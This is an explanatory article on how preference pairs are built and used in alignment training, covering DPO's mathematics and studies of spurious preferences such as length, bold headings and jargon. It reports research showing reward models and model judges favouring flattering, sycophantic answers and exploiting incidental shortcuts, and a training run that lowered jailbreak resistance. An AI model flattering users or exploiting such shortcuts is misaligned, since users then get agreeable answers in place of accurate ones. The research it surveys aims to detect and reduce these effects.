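# What makes a good preference pair for alignment training

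## What a preference pair is and how training uses it

A preference pair is a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks one response as better. Developers use these pairs in alignment training, the stage that teaches a language model to behave as people want. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing and, usually, to imitate good answers. It can still produce both good and bad answers, and training on the pairs makes good ones more likely relative to bad ones.

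A preference pair for the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" might contain the responses "The capital of Australia is Canberra." and "The capital of Australia is Sydney." The label marks the Canberra answer as better, which makes it the chosen response and the Sydney answer the rejected response. The pair is meant to teach correctness, its intended property. Because the two sentences differ only in their last word, a model can learn little else from them. Most real pairs differ in more ways, and a model in training picks up any systematic difference between chosen and rejected responses, intended or not.

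Comparisons suit this training because a model trained on a wide range of text picks up many things that nobody wants it to repeat. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. The model should be able to recognize the misconception, but it should not assert it in half of its answers on the topic. The paper adds that judgments of which answer is better are often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

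### Where prompts, responses and labels come from

Prompts come from users' questions, forum posts and older collections of instructions. Language models write most of the responses. Labels come from more varied sources, the oldest of which is human annotation. One dataset that Rafailov and colleagues use contains about 170,000 dialogues between a person and an assistant built by the AI company Anthropic. Each dialogue ends with two model-written responses and a label showing which one a human preferred.

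Human labels are expensive, so many dataset builders use a strong language model as the judge. To build the UltraFeedback dataset, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. For each instruction, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17 and had each write an answer. OpenAI's GPT-4 then compared the four answers side by side, scored them from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave a written rationale. The team deliberately included larger and smaller models from the same family in the pool so that answers in the same style would vary in quality.

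To turn scored responses into pairs, the widely used "binarized" version of UltraFeedback takes the response with the highest overall score as chosen and picks one of the other three at random as rejected. The quality gap therefore varies at random, from pairs that match the best response with the second best to pairs that match it with the worst.

A reward model, which developers have trained on earlier preference pairs to score any response, can also supply the label. Sometimes an ordinary classifier supplies it instead. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 film review openings, formed all six possible pairs for each opening, and used a sentiment classifier to mark the more positive continuation in each pair as preferred.

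When a task has a checkable outcome, a program can label the responses. It can compare a maths solution's final number with the known answer, or count the bullet points when a prompt asks for exactly three. Such checks are inexpensive and consistent, but they can be wrong. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, marked solutions as correct when the final answer was right, and noted that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, describe the opposite error, where a model ends an email with the exact phrase the user asked for but puts it in bold, so a naive text match marks it as a failure.

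Responses also differ in where they come from. An on-policy response is sampled from the model being trained ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for a model that chooses outputs), while an off-policy response comes from another source, such as a different model or a human writer. UltraFeedback is off-policy for almost any model trained on it. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) shows how to make an on-policy counterpart by keeping the prompts, sampling two new responses to each from the current model, and using PairRM, a model built to compare responses, to choose between them. The researchers also relabelled the original UltraFeedback pairs with PairRM so that the two datasets would have the same judge and differ only in their responses.

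The distinction matters because training on a fixed set of pairs gives no direct signal about responses that are missing from it. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-learning methods, give this as the reason that methods that sample fresh responses can work with narrower starting data. The model changes as it trains, so its early responses gradually become off-policy. Iterative schemes therefore alternate between sampling new pairs and training on them. However, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, cite earlier work in which relying heavily on on-policy data made training unstable.

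### From labels to rewards

A label records only which response won. To learn from it, most methods assume a model of how labels arise, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden numerical quality, the reward $r(x,y)$. The probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

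$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the judge picks each response half the time. If they differ by 1, the judge picks the response with the higher reward 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95% of the time. The probability depends only on this difference, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

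Raheja and Pochhi list two common ways that real judges depart from this model. People's preferences can be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A. Annotators also disagree with each other, which a single reward for everyone cannot represent. The model is still used because it turns many verdicts into something a computer can fit.

The older use of preference pairs is to fit a reward model. Developers take a language model and replace its final output with a single number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the adjustable parameters. They then adjust $\phi$ to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimising

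$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner), $y_l$ is the rejected one (the loser), and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset. Suppose the reward model gives the Canberra answer a score of 1.2 and the Sydney answer a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the probability of the correct label is 0.73 and the loss for this pair is 0.31. Widening the difference would lower the loss.

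Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* that this loss treats all preferences as equally strong. A pair the judge hesitated over enters the formula in the same way as a pair in which one answer is plainly wrong. Some variants subtract a required margin inside $\sigma$, larger for stronger preferences, but then someone has to supply the strength of each preference as well as its direction.

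Once the reward model exists, reinforcement learning puts it to work. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

In this expression, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the two models have drifted apart, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Without that penalty, training could push the model toward strange responses that the reward model scores highly only because its training data contained nothing like them. When humans provide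 the labels, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### Direct preference optimization

RLHF requires a second model and a delicate reinforcement-learning stage. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from a known fact about the RLHF goal, namely that its best solution has an exact formula:

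$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

In words, take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that they add up to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it sums over every possible response. But solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

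and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The awkward term is the same for both responses and drops out. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

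Each fraction is the model's current probability for a response divided by the reference model's. Its logarithm, the log-ratio, is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. Multiplying the log-ratio by $\beta$ gives the response's implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$. The expression inside $\sigma$ is the implicit reward margin, $m = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$, which measures how much training has raised the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's.

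The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training steps the opposite way:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ means the rate of change with respect to each parameter. The bracketed difference pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. It is multiplied by a weight, $\sigma(-m)$, which is the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the wrong ordering. Pairs the model still orders incorrectly therefore have a larger weight than pairs it already orders correctly.

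Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original experiments. At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so for every pair in the dataset both log-ratios and the margin are 0, the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$, and the weight is 0.5. Now suppose training raises the chosen response's log-ratio by 2, making that response about seven times as likely as before, and lowers the rejected response's by 3, making it about one-twentieth as likely. The margin is then $0.1 \times (2 + 3) = 0.5$, the loss falls to about 0.474, and the weight falls to about 0.378. The table adds two other cases.

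| Situation | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Pair partly learned | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| Model moved the wrong way | −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |
| Pair thoroughly learned | +20 | −30 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

By the last row, the pair contributes almost nothing to training. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so the margin also reaches 0.5 if the chosen response's log-ratio falls by 1 and the rejected response's falls by 6. Training has then made the chosen response less likely when it was supposed to make it more likely, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

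Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with a cruder rule that raised the log-probability of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected ones, without DPO's reference model or its weight on each pair. On summarization, the model trained with the cruder rule degenerated into repeating the word "when", while the DPO model did not break down this way. In comparisons scored by GPT-4, the DPO model's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for a model trained by reinforcement learning. The largest models tested had 6 billion parameters, which is small by later standards.

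Unlike preference training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the imitation stage that usually comes first, does not use the rejected response. Its loss for one example is $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the chosen response when SFT is run on preference data. Changing the rejected response from "Sydney" to "Melbourne", or to gibberish, therefore has no effect on SFT.

DPO and SFT also differ in how they treat individual words. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, the words or word fragments the model produces one at a time. In the Canberra pair, the terms for "The capital of Australia is" are identical for both responses and cancel in the DPO gradient, leaving only the terms for the last word and the full stop after it. SFT has no such cancellation, so it raises the probability of the stock phrasing along with the fact. When Rafailov and colleagues ran SFT on the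 chosen summaries alone, the model did not improve significantly on its starting point, so at least in that experiment, the comparison provided information that imitation did not.

### The data and tests that studies share

Much research on preference pairs uses UltraFeedback for training and reports results on the same few tests. AlpacaEval 2 gives a model 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one that GPT-4 Turbo itself wrote. The model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) added a length-controlled version, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, which works similarly but uses 500 difficult prompts that users typed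 into Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare anonymous models.

The other two tests need no judge. IFEval, by Zhou and colleagues, has 541 prompts with 25 types of instruction that a program can verify, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. GSM8K, by Cobbe and colleagues, has 8,500 grade-school maths problems, each with a single final answer to check. About 1,000 of the problems are reserved for testing.

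It helps to use both kinds of test. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and a closely related model scores AlpacaEval 2, so a higher score could reflect a bias the two share rather than an improvement in the trained model. Gains on one kind of test also may not carry over to another. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that, for SFT data, methods that select a smaller, better training set improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the full, unselected data did better on IFEval.

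## How a pair can teach a difference nobody intended

Suppose someone asks whether educated people in medieval Europe thought the Earth was flat. One answer quotes two medieval astronomy textbooks, presents its points in a clear order and is 300 words long. The other reaches the same conclusion in 90 words, but cites no sources and presents its points in a muddled order. An annotator picks the longer answer.

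If the dataset builder wants this pair to teach the use of primary sources, that is its intended property. Any other difference between the two responses, such as clarity or length, is an incidental difference. Incidental differences can be harmless or even welcome, as clarity is here. But the label shows only which response won. A model could fit this pair by favouring sources, clear prose or long answers, and the DPO loss could fall just as far in each case.

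Which of these the model learns depends on the rest of the dataset, because the annotator's reasons never enter the loss. If chosen responses elsewhere always have better sources but are longer only about half the time, sourcing predicts the label much better than length does. If they are also nearly always longer, both habits lower the loss, so training reinforces both. The model then acquires a spurious preference, which is a preference for an incidental feature that correlated with the label in the data. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* gives verbosity, an agreeable tone and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as examples of features that reward models exploit in this way.

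### Where DPO is heading

Pan and colleagues worked out which model would minimise the DPO loss on a given set of pairs. Let $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ be the share of chosen responses to prompt $x$ that are $y$, and let $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ be the same share among rejected responses. The best model is then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

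The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for a response by a factor that grows with how much more often the response appears as chosen than as rejected. The symbol $\propto$ means that the results must still be rescaled to add up to one. The formula holds whether or not the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. It has no term for quality, so a feature that is common among chosen responses and rare among rejected ones gains probability whatever the reason for the imbalance. The derivation assumes, for simplicity, that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently.

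Suppose 70% of chosen responses and 40% of rejected responses are long, the responses differ in nothing else, and the reference model writes long answers half the time. The ratio of the chosen share to the rejected share is $0.7/0.4 = 1.75$ for long answers and $0.3/0.6 = 0.5$ for short ones. With $\beta = 1$, the model that minimises the DPO loss therefore writes $1.75/0.5 = 3.5$ long answers for every short one, so 78% of its answers are long. SFT on the chosen responses would train the model to write long answers 70% of the time, so DPO makes long answers more common than they are among the chosen responses.

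With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 10, and $3.5^{10}$ is about 276,000, so the best model would write one short answer in about every 276,000 answers. Pan and colleagues note that developers often set $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1, so this extreme case is closer to practice.

If the two answers' lengths are independent, the chosen answer is long and the rejected one short in 42% of pairs ($0.7 \times 0.6$), and the reverse is true in 12% ($0.3 \times 0.4$). In the other 46%, both answers have the same length, so those pairs give no information about length. Among the pairs that differ in length, the long answer is preferred 78% of the time (42 of every 54). The loss is lowest when the implicit reward margin between a long and a short answer matches that 78% preference, which requires a margin of $\log 3.5 = 1.25$. The margin is $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-ratios, so that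 difference must be 1.25 when $\beta = 1$ and 12.5 when $\beta = 0.1$.

Independence is a strong assumption, since real pairs come from a side-by-side comparison of two answers to one prompt. Without it, the same 70% and 40% are compatible with odds from 2 to 1 (a long answer beats a short one in 60% of pairs and loses in 30%) up to infinity (a short answer never beats a long one). With $\beta = 1$, the best model would then write long answers between 67% and 100% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, even the lowest odds of 2 to 1 become 1,024 to 1, so the best model would still almost always write long answers.

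Real training stops well short of this point, partly because developers usually make only a few passes over the data, in small steps. The push toward length also weakens as the weight on correctly ordered pairs falls. In the example, the net push has fallen to about a sixth of its initial strength by the time the margin reaches 1. The proof also assumes that the model can set the probability of each response freely. A neural network can't do this, because every response depends on the same parameters and updates from different pairs interfere with each other.

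However, stopping short of the optimum gives only partial protection. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 0.2 is about a sixth of the way there, yet at that margin the model already gives long answers 88% of the time.

### The bold-heading experiment

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) made the number of bold section headings the only systematic difference between paired responses. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on responses with known numbers of headings, then counted the headings in its answers to new prompts.

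| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |

In the 3-over-2 pairs, the preferred response had three headings and the rejected one had two, both fewer than the model wrote before training. DPO on these pairs still raised the count nearly fourteenfold, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Swapping the labels drove the count below two. When both responses had three headings, the count barely moved, so the one-heading difference caused these changes, rather than DPO training in general. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the model's count toward three, but SFT can also overshoot, as it did in the run on nine headings.

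Geng and colleagues intended their pairs to differ in the number of headings, because they wanted to know whether a model can improve by learning from responses worse than its own. The loss has no term for intent, so a dataset builder who consistently chose well-sourced answers with three headings over unsourced answers with two would teach the model to prefer more headings as well as good sourcing.

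The result also shows a limit of the theory. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO leaves a response's probability unchanged if the response never appears in the data. Yet answers with 81 headings never appeared in these pairs, and they became typical. The theorem and the density-ratio formula both assume that training can adjust each response's probability separately. But a network's parameters are shared across responses, so it learns a general tendency toward more headings, and nothing in a set of 3-over-2 pairs indicates where to stop. A spurious preference can therefore move a model's answers far outside the range of its training data.

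This result comes from one small model and one conspicuous feature that differed in the same direction between the chosen and rejected responses in every pair. In ordinary preference data, incidental features correlate with the label much less consistently.

### Five features in real preference data

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked at what happens with those weaker associations. They studied five features:

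- length, meaning extra words that add little information
- structure, meaning lists where prose would do
- jargon, meaning technical terms the reader doesn't need
- sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user
- vagueness, meaning many general claims in place of a few specific ones

To isolate each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other so that both carried whatever traces rewriting leaves. They made 100 such pairs per feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted as the human preference. Paid online workers judged the first four features. The researchers judged vagueness themselves because those questions required knowledge of language-processing research.

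They then gave the same pairs to four reward models trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference pairs, and to three general-purpose models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Across the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons.

Reward models differed from people much more on some features than on others. They preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. They also chose the vaguer version in about 61% of pairs, and they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the vagueness pairs and more than half of the jargon pairs. Their strongest preference was for lists, at 89.5%, but people liked the lists about as much, so this preference was hardly a mistake by the human standard. On sycophancy,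 the reward models stayed close to people, but the general-purpose judges picked the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people picked it about half the time.

To trace these preferences back to the data, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork pairs. When exactly one of the two responses used a list, it was the chosen response 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Length, vagueness and sycophancy had about the same correlation with the training labels as with people's verdicts on the rewritten pairs.

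Those verdicts, averaged over the five features, had a correlation of −0.12 with the presence of the feature. The reward models' verdicts on the same pairs had a correlation of +0.36. On average, people mildly disliked the features, but the reward models clearly favored responses that had them.

Part of this amplification comes from how reward models work. Suppose a reward model learns from its data only that jargon wins 54.4% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, jargon is then worth a bonus of only $\log(0.544/0.456) = 0.18$. But if two answers are otherwise equal, the one with jargon scores higher every time, so a slight lean in the labels can decide all the close comparisons. This doesn't explain everything, since the training labels show no comparable lean toward vague answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues' evidence on this point is also correlational, and some of the preference may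 come from the language models underlying the reward models.

The researchers ran a more direct test by changing the training data. They took Skywork pairs in which neither response had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. They left the chosen response unchanged, so only the rejected response had the feature. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, added some ordinary pairs for the structure and jargon features, and trained the reward models further on the result. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

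| Feature | Change in how often reward models preferred it | Change in disagreement with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

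The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often the models and people preferred the feature fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models rank better answers higher, hardly changed. A few hundred pairs can evidently shift a preference learned from a much larger dataset.

The improvement is uneven, though. The interval for the change in disagreement excludes zero only for vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, probably because the new pairs include the feature only in rejected responses, which teaches the model to penalize it rather than ignore it. The reward models had already matched people on lists and favored flattery less than people did, so the extra pairs left them favoring both less than people do. A builder using this method first needs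 to know how much people like the feature.

### Two sources of a spurious preference

Counting how often a feature goes with the label, as in the figures of 65.5% and 54.4%, catches only one of the ways a spurious preference can arise. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) identifies two, mean bias and correlation leakage. The paper describes each response by a list of measurable features, some of which make the response better, while the rest are incidental. It assumes a simple model whose log-probability for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features, plus a term that is the same for all responses to a prompt. DPO then amounts to finding the weights, and an incidental feature should get a weight of zero.

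Mean bias occurs when chosen responses, on average, have more of an incidental feature than rejected ones. Because all pairs count equally at the start, the first update moves the model in the direction of the average difference between chosen and rejected responses. If chosen responses are longer on average, the weight on length starts to rise at the first step.

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, describe a natural case in which mean bias outweighed the intended lesson. They wanted a model to answer questions about documents it had already studied. They paired a reference answer, as the chosen response, with the model's own attempt, as the rejected response, so that DPO would suppress the model's errors. But about two thirds of the attempts were factually correct. In those pairs, the two responses differed only in style, such as length and wording, and DPO made correct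 answers less likely because they lacked the reference answers' style. Training on the pairs with standard DPO did not improve the model's accuracy.

Their remedy uses a language model to find the pairs in which both answers are right. It then swaps the labels on those pairs and weights them so that the average stylistic difference across the whole dataset is zero. Accuracy improved with this change.

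Setting the average difference to zero removes mean bias, but it can leave correlation leakage in place. Let $q$ be how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one, and let $s$ be how much longer it is, with $s$ negative if it is shorter. With just these two features, and as long as the implicit reward margins stay small, Moya and colleagues' solution gives length the weight

$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[q^2]\,\mathbb{E}[s] \;-\; \mathbb{E}[qs]\,\mathbb{E}[q]}{\mathbb{E}[q^2]\,\mathbb{E}[s^2] - \mathbb{E}[qs]^2}.$$

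This is the weight relative to the reference model's, and $\mathbb{E}$ is again the average over all pairs. The term with $\mathbb{E}[s]$, the average length difference, is the mean bias. It vanishes when chosen and rejected responses have the same average length. The term with $\mathbb{E}[qs]$ is the leakage, which vanishes only if the length difference is also unrelated to the size of the quality difference.

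A small example shows how leakage works. Suppose half the pairs are close, with $q = 1$, and half are clear, with $q = 3$. In the close pairs the chosen response is one unit longer, and in the clear pairs it is one unit shorter. Length is perfectly balanced, since $\mathbb{E}[s] = 0$. But $\mathbb{E}[q] = 2$, $\mathbb{E}[q^2] = 5$, $\mathbb{E}[s^2] = 1$ and $\mathbb{E}[qs] = -1$, so

$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{0 + 2}{5 - 1} = \frac{1}{\beta}.$$

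The weight on quality is also $1/\beta$, so the model gives a unit of extra length the same weight as a unit of extra quality, even though longer responses won no more often than shorter ones.

This happens because, for small margins, the DPO loss behaves like a penalty for departing from a margin that is the same for every pair, however much better the winner was. A model that relied on quality alone would give the clear pairs three times the margin of the close ones. Adding credit for length makes the margins more even by raising them in the close pairs and lowering them in the clear ones. In the example the fit is perfect, with a margin of $1 + 1 = 2$ in the close pairs and $3 - 1 = 2$ in the clear pairs.

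Reversing the pattern, so that chosen responses are longer in the clear pairs and shorter in the close ones, gives length a weight of $-1/\beta$. The model then learns to favor shorter answers, which is also unintended. To remove both effects here, a builder would have to balance length separately within the close pairs and within the clear pairs. The example's margins of 2 are larger than the approximation strictly allows, so it indicates the direction of the effect but not its size.

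Collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't help. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Selective Tie Learning* that mean bias and leakage depend only on the distribution the pairs come from, and a larger sample just estimates that same distribution more precisely. In one of the earlier paper's experiments, a small neural network trained with DPO correctly ordered only about 25% of test pairs in which the incidental features pointed to the worse option. This is worse than guessing, and accuracy stayed at that level as the training set grew.

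The damage depends on whether the association between the feature and quality changes after training. Moya and colleagues trained a language model with DPO to choose between descriptions of hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Other details, such as the building's age, the size of the lobby and the number of employees, had no effect on quality but correlated with it in the training pairs. The model chose correctly in 92% of new pairs with the same pattern, in 74% when the researchers suppressed the association, and in 64% when they reversed it. A developer who tested the model only on held-out pairs from the original dataset would have measured 92% accuracy and missed the problem. The researchers could separate quality from the correlated details this cleanly because the hotels were synthetic, and natural preference data doesn't allow that.

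## How large the quality gap should be, and how good the chosen response

Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 10. One preference pair puts an answer that scored 9 over one that scored 7, and another puts a 3 over a 1. Both pairs have a quality gap of 2, but the first moves a model toward a very good answer and the second moves it toward a poor one. DPO treats the two pairs alike, because its loss uses which answer was preferred but not the scores.

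Two responses can differ in quality even when both are right or both are wrong. Suppose the prompt asks for the product of 17 and 24, which is 408. A pair with "408" chosen over "398" has a correctness gap. A pair with "398" chosen over "4,080" has two wrong answers, one much closer than the other. A judge may also score two right answers 9 and 7 because one is explained better.

| Pair | Quality gap | Chosen response | Correctness gap |
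|---|---|---|---|
| 9 over 7, both right | 2 | very good | no |
| 3 over 1, both wrong | 2 | poor | no |
| 408 over 398 | depends on the judge | right | yes |
| 398 over 4,080 | depends on the judge | wrong | no |

The size of the gap and the quality of the chosen response are hard to vary separately. On a scale from 1 to 5, a gap of 3 is possible only if the chosen response scores at least 4, whereas a gap of 0.5 can occur almost anywhere on the scale. A builder who keeps only pairs with wide gaps will therefore tend to keep better chosen responses too, and may attribute to the gap an improvement that came from those responses. Two studies from 2025 tried to separate the two effects. Geng and colleagues concluded that the gap matters more, while Pan and colleagues concluded that the quality of the chosen response does.

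### Learning from weak answers

Geng and colleagues tested the claim that a model can improve on pairs in which neither response is better than what it already writes. Their bold-heading experiment was a toy version of this test. To test it with real quality differences, they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters, answer 50,000 prompts. They paired each answer, as the chosen response, with one from the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The chosen responses were the larger model's own, so they could not exceed its ability. DPO on these pairs raised that model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Swapping the labels lowered the average to 63.2, and SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7. These results fit the claim, but a gain of 0.4 points is small.

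Geng and colleagues ran their larger experiment on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that has been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. The institute's preference data for this model contained responses from strong models with up to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o scored the responses at a cost of about $10,000. The researchers kept the prompts but had one small model write every chosen response and the next smaller model in its family write every rejected one, without using a judge to score them.

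| Preference data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

Training on chosen responses from Alibaba's open 3B Qwen model worked as well as training on the original data, although GPT-4o rated those responses lower than the original ones (3.98 against 4.44 out of 5). The same recipe also matched the original data with a different starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT (55.0 against 54.8).

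Qwen 3B averages 57.5 on these benchmarks, almost the same as Tülu before preference training, but the two models differ widely on individual benchmarks. On the competition problems in MATH, Qwen 3B scores 63.1 and Tülu 31.2, so the chosen solutions were often far better than what the student could produce. Qwen 3B was ahead on seven of the eleven benchmarks, which account for about 85% of the total gain. Of the four where it was behind, Tülu improved greatly only on IFEval, from 71.3 to 78.6 with a teacher that scores 64.0. The Llama pairing provides another fairly clear example of a student learning beyond its teacher. Tülu's accuracy on the grade-school problems of GSM8K rose from 76.0 to 81.5, with chosen responses from a model that scores 75.7. Students can therefore learn beyond their teacher, but this explains less of the headline result than one would expect from the averages.

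The researchers measured the effect of the gap by building a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B, always with the larger model's answer as chosen. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. Tülu's performance after training rose with the average gap until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve.

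The quality of the chosen responses mattered up to a point. Qwen 1.5B is much weaker than Tülu, and its answers produced a smaller gain than the quality gap would predict. Once the chosen responses came from a model about as good as Tülu, better ones added little. This comparison uses the best result for each chosen model, which favours the large models because a 72B model has six possible partners and a 1.5B model has only one. That bias makes the levelling-off more convincing. SFT helped only when the answers came from models stronger than Tülu, and even SFT on the 72B model's answers improved Tülu less than DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model. Tülu had already been through SFT on strong data, so further imitation may have had little to add.

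Tülu ended up worse than with no preference training when the chosen responses came from a 72B model and the rejected ones from either a 32B or a 14B model. During training on these pairs, the probabilities of both responses fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is particularly harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then pushes the model away from good behaviour. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, a chosen response rated 9 and a rejected response rated 8 make a poor pair for a model whose own responses rate 6, even though the chosen response is excellent.

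A model that is better on average can also be worse on a particular property. Training Tülu to prefer Qwen 3B's responses over Qwen 1.5B's lowered its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training, from 90.1 to 74.7. The original data lowered it only to 79.1. Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so the label favoured the worse model on this property. That doesn't fully explain the drop, since Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B and training on that pairing still lowered Tülu's score to 82.0. The researchers think the Tülu prompts may bring out few useful differences in safety.

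### Why the difference between two poor teachers can help

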